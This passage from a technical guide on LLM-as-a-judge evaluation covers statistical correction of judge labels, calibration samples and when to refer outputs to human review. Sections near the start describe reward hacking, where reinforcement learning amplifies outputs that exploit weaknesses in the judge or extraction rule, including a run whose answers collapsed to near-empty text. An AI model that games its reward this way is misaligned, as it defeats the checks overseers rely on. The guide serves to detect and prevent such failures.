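A separate verdict field protects the extraction rule from manipulation by the graded text, but the text can still mislead the judge. If it does, the judge will put the wrong verdict in the field and the rule will record it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that even strong judges sometimes mark near-empty answers as correct. Checking the verdict against the judge's other fields, as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* does, helps only a little, because a misled judge may well fill in those fields to match the wrong verdict.

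### Training a model on the labels

When the reward in reinforcement learning is a label, training favours any output that the judge and the extraction rule together accept, whether it is good or bad, so rare errors can become common.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a worthless feature that earns a pass 95% of the time, while its other answers pass 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its average reward, the odds that an answer has the feature grow by a factor of e^(0.95 − 0.50) ≈ 1.57 per round. The feature appears in 48% of answers after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. Auditors checking the model before training would have found the flaw in 1% of answers and probably dismissed it.

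The flaw may lie in the judge or in the rule. Let j be the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and m the share of its written fails on bad answers that the rule misreads as passes. If the rule reads every written pass correctly, then

share of bad answers labelled "pass" = j + (1 − j) × m

With j at 5% and m at 2%, the share is 6.9%. If the model learns to exploit a weakness in the judge and j rises to 40%, the share rises to 41.2%. If it learns to exploit a weakness in the rule instead and m rises to 40%, the share rises to 43.0%. These totals are almost the same, so someone has to read the judge's outputs to find out which weakness the model is exploiting.

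Zhao and colleagues describe a training run in which the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the judge kept rewarding answers with no content. This was clearly the judge's error, since it had approved those answers, and stricter parsing would have changed nothing. Retraining judges on examples of empty answers marked as wrong largely solved the problem. The paper also separately reports how often each judge's output could be parsed and how often its verdicts matched people's, which distinguishes parsing errors from judge errors.

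A model could exploit an extraction rule through the same mechanism, though their case doesn't show this happening. A rule that counts hedged rationales as passes rewards answers that make the judge hedge. If unreadable judge outputs carry no penalty, a weak model gains from answers that the judge can't finish assessing.

Developers can watch for this during training by tracking the frequency of each label, the share of unreadable outputs, and the share of labels from each search pattern. A sudden rise in labels from a weak pattern is a good reason to stop and read some outputs. The pass rate is harder to interpret because it should also rise if training works.

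Stable frequencies don't guarantee correct labels either. In Kotte's audit, a model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the reference labels. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

### Coding a random sample and the suspicious cases

Human coders can catch errors that frequencies don't reveal. As when checking a reader model, they need a random sample and a separate sample of suspicious cases, which here include outputs with long quotations. If the rule misreads 1% of outputs, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no misreadings, and training can amplify such rare errors. Developers need fresh samples at intervals during training, because the outputs checked at the start soon stop being typical.

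Kotte suggests labelling 50 to 100 items and calculating the errors separately for each important label. A sample of that size can reveal a major fault, but it can't establish that a rule is accurate. Five errors among 50 items, for example, are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce false conclusions. Using 100 human labels alone lowered the false positive rate to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Statistical corrections could bring false positives close to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the best model on a human-labelled sample reduced the risk by only about four percentage points compared with always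 using GPT-4o. It made little difference whether people labelled random texts or texts the model seemed likely to get wrong. The comparison somewhat favours human labels because the study treats them as the truth.

Analysts could manipulate human coding too, by choosing sympathetic coders or rewording the codebook until the labels suit them. Baumann and colleagues consider this too costly to be practical on a large scale. But a sample of 100 judge outputs is cheap enough to code twice, so researchers should publish the codebook and sampling method before coding starts.

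## Correcting reported totals for labelling errors

If people label a sample of the same items, researchers can estimate how often the automatic labels are wrong and correct the total. The arithmetic comes from medical screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

Two rates describe the errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that get the label "bad", and *specificity* is the share of fine outputs that get the label "fine". If θ is the true share of bad outputs, the reported share p consists of the bad outputs that the labels catch and the fine ones that they wrongly flag:

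p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that have nothing to do with the truth. (The formula assumes that every output has a label, so unreadable outputs need separate treatment, such as the lowest and highest possible rates described earlier.)

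### Adding the extraction rule's errors

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The extraction rule correctly extracts the verdict from 97% of rationales where the verdict is "bad" and 98% of those where it is "fine". Suppose also that extraction errors depend only on the judge's verdict, not on whether that verdict is right.

A bad output can then get the label "bad" in two ways. Either the judge catches it and the rule reads the rationale correctly, or the judge misses it and the rule misreads "fine" as "bad". The same reasoning applies to fine outputs, so for the whole chain

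sensitivity = 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.8275

specificity = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.9325

reported rate = 0.8275 × 0.10 + 0.0675 × 0.90 = 14.35%

| Error rates used in the correction | J | Estimated rate of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.35% |
| The judge's alone | 0.80 | 11.7% |
| The whole chain's | 0.76 | 10.0% |

Researchers can easily end up in the middle row by accident if they have someone read the judge's rationales during calibration but use a parser for the full run, or if they take the judge's error rates from a paper that used a different parser. To get the bottom row, they have to compare human labels for the items with the final recorded labels. A double-coded sample of the judge's text can't replace this comparison, because it measures only the extraction rule. If the parser changes later, the human labels are still valid, so researchers only need to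 run the new parser on the stored outputs to recalibrate.

Calibrating on final labels also avoids the assumption about misreading, which may well be false. The entailment model in *PRIMEAPE*, for example, read the judges' wrong verdicts less reliably than their right ones.

Uncorrected totals can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In this example, the chain overstates any true rate below about 28% and understates any rate above it. A model with 40% bad outputs would have a reported rate of 37.15%, and a true gap of 30 points between the two models would be reported as 22.8 points.

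False alarms matter most when bad outputs are rare. If one output in a thousand were bad, this chain would produce about 81 false alarms for every bad output it caught. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm in pregnancy, dealt with a similarly low rate by applying the correction only within a preselected set of reports where such cases were far more common. This is sensible, but the correction then can't account for cases that the preselection missed.

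The corrected total also depends on who supplied the human labels, because the correction cannot resolve disagreements between annotators that the codebook should settle. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the correction to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The model had labelled 23.3% of them educational, and the correction reduced this to 19.5%. With only the first annotator's labels as the reference, the corrected figure was 12.7%, and with only the second's it was 24.0%.

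### What a small calibration sample costs

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a few hundred labels are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of automatic labels, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration sample contains m₁ bad outputs and m₀ fine ones. Increasing n shrinks only the first term.

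With 10,000 automatic labels and 200 human labels, 20 of them for bad outputs, a corrected rate of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.9 points. The margin would be 0.9 points if the error rates were known exactly. Calibrating on 100 bad and 100 fine outputs instead would widen it to 6.0 points, because there would be fewer fine outputs for estimating the false-alarm rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, since it applies to nine tenths of the outputs.

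Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, for a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. However, their formula seems to require about 200 positive and 200 negative labels. The example is also a favourable one, because the corrected rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero isn't counted. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

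*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how much a few calibration errors can affect a corrected rate. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review comments on scientific papers as similar or not. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Correcting a reported rate below 3.2% would therefore give a negative result, which the study sets to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so this cutoff is very uncertain. The study reasonably redraws both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate when it calculates its intervals.

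Sometimes the human labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge labels. In the example, the 200 human labels alone would give 10% with a margin of 4.2 points, which is narrower than the corrected figure's margin. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found that human labels alone had lower variance in every case, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the corrected labels from GPT-4.1-mini had lower variance than human labels alone.

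### Combining human and automatic labels

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the total without dividing by J. People label a random sample of the outputs, and researchers calculate how far the automatic rate of bad outputs exceeds the human rate in that sample. They then subtract this difference from the automatic rate for all outputs. If the automatic labels mark 29 of the 200 sampled outputs as bad and people mark 20, the difference is 4.5 percentage points and the estimate is 14.35 − 4.5 = 9.85%.

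A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human rate instead:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (automatic rate overall − automatic rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the same calculation as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the automatic labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the two sets of labels are correlated. In the example it is about 0.55, which gives 9.92%.

| Method, with 200 human and 10,000 automatic labels | 95% margin of error |
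|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.9 points |
| Human labels only | 4.2 points |
| Prediction-powered | 3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 3.2 points |

The 10,000 automatic labels therefore help about as much as 140 extra human labels would. This gain is modest, even though the chain labels 92% of outputs correctly.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering of the three combined methods holds in large samples for any imperfect but informative judge. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by J, as Rogan-Gladen does, widens the intervals most when J is small.

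Lee and colleagues defend Rogan-Gladen on different grounds. Prediction-powered methods require a calibration sample with the same mix of outputs as the full set. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay stable, so it can reuse last month's human labels even if the model being evaluated has since improved. PPI++ is better for a one-off evaluation with freshly sampled labels. Rogan-Gladen is the only one of the three methods with even a fragile justification for repeatedly using an old calibration set.

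Further refinements bring smaller gains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about the same gain as adding roughly 20 labels to a sample of 200. Applying the method separately to outputs on which the judge was more and less confident lowered the squared error by up to about 30%. The estimate is slightly biased if the range is wrong. When 10% of outputs are bad, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

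A developer may only need to show that the rate of bad outputs is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate what the reported rate would be if the true rate were at the limit, then subtract a safety margin for sampling error. With a limit of 15%, that reported rate is 18.15% in the example. With 200 human labels, the margin lowers the cut-off to about 14.75%, so the example's reported rate of 14.35% narrowly passes. If the error rates were known exactly, the cut-off would be about 17.5%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap", and every practical method they tested had this gap.

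### When correction reverses a comparison

Reusing one calibration set for several models saves money, but the judge may make different errors on each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using two judges. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
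|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction greatly widened the gap in that model's favour, with confidence intervals that still excluded zero. Correcting two models with the same calibration figures divides the gap between their reported rates by J, whether or not the gap is real. Both judges were far worse at assessing Gemma 3 (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53), so a large part of the gap was an artefact. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to use. PPI++ favoured the right model but gave the wrong size for the gap.

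Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. This would have given readers clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the intervals for the difference included zero. Gemma 3's true lead in maths was only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. When two models are close, even a small difference in how the judge treats them can change which one appears to lead.

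An extraction rule causes the same trouble if it misreads one model's verdicts more often than another's. A change of prompt can cause it too. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied whether six models made unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as invented films. Fixed rules labelled the clear responses and a judge labelled the rest. The labels had an F1 score of 0.916 overall, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. There were only 48 responses per prompt, so some of that spread could be chance. With these labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. With labels from a separate reference model, the increase was 2.3 points, and the true increase could easily be zero.

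For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected the automatic labels using those 48 responses per prompt and estimated an effect of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same items under both prompts and comparing them directly gave a more precise estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from a language model, so they may be wrong too, but a study with human labels could use the same design.

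### A monitor that reported nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them, such as the agent failing to place orders that customers had confirmed.

Rogan-Gladen can't correct this reported rate of zero, because the numerator becomes specificity − 1, which is never above zero. If the check never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so J is also zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Prediction-powered inference would correctly return the rate from the human-labelled sample, but the automatic labels would contribute nothing to the estimate.

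The judge had noticed many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. A later keyword search of the saved notes found 114 that described a fault in confirming the order or in the contents of the cart. The judge had filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for such faults. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the form, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. The information was lost between the judge's text and the final label, so the remedy was a better codebook and a working extraction step.

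### Deciding about a single output

Correcting the total doesn't correct any individual label. In the worked example, 10,000 outputs produce 1,435 flags. The correction gives 1,000 bad outputs but can't identify them. About 605 of the flagged outputs are fine, and about 170 bad ones aren't flagged. Someone who has to release or block a particular output needs to know how likely its label is to be wrong, and whether a person should check it.

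*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the rule for when to ask. Let e be the probability that the label is wrong, L the cost of a wrong label, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the label is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the label costs e × L on average, and a review costs c + r × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

e > c/L + r

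The earlier example had 100 verdicts, sorted into clear passes, hedged passes and fails. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to releasing a bad output, 20 to blocking a good one and 5 to each review, and that reviewers are wrong 2% of the time.

| Judge's conclusion | Chance that the label is wrong | Review if above | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 5% | 7% | Release |
| Hedged pass | 40% | 7% | Ask a person |
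| Fail | 10% | 27% | Block |

Releasing a hedged pass would cost 40 on average and blocking it would cost 12, while a review costs 7. The threshold differs between passes and fails because the two mistakes have different costs, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also notes. If there are too few reviewers, that paper's rule is to send them the cases with the largest expected saving first.

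The same calculation works for conflicts, such as a verdict line that contradicts its rationale or a parser and a reader model that disagree. Someone has to check a sample of each type of conflict to estimate how often the label is wrong. If only 3% of the labels in one type are wrong, reviewing every case would waste money at these costs.

Developers can also set a threshold on the judge's confidence. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used labelled data to choose thresholds that guarantee a given level of agreement with people, and passed uncertain cases to stronger judges. On part of Chatbot Arena, they reached over 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the comparisons. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) applied the idea to factual answers. Their judge searches the web when it is unsure and leaves the case for a person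 if it is still unsure. The threshold has to keep a cautious upper estimate of the error rate below the target. For a target of 5% with 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 accepted verdicts in the labelled data with no errors.

Strict error limits leave many answers for people to judge. When Qwen3-14B judged another small model's answers with a 10% error limit, it could settle 78% of one set of trivia questions but only 26% of a set that requires combining several facts. At 5%, the figures fell to 21% and 2%. Stronger judges would presumably settle more. The limit applies to the average across accepted verdicts, so some kinds of item can have a much higher error rate.

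Confident mistakes pass any such threshold. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the JEV judge was wrong on 2.1% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 on one benchmark and 6.5% on another. Asking more judges may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases in which a related judge was confidently wrong. The models gave the judge's answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the reference labels may have been wrong, but agreement between judges is still weak evidence that a label is safe to accept.

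People therefore need to check a small random sample of the cases that the system accepted with confidence. This sample also helps correct the total, because labels from referred cases alone would make the judge look worse than it is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance. The simplest way to meet that condition is to count the referred outputs by their human labels and use a random sample of the other outputs to correct the rest of the total.
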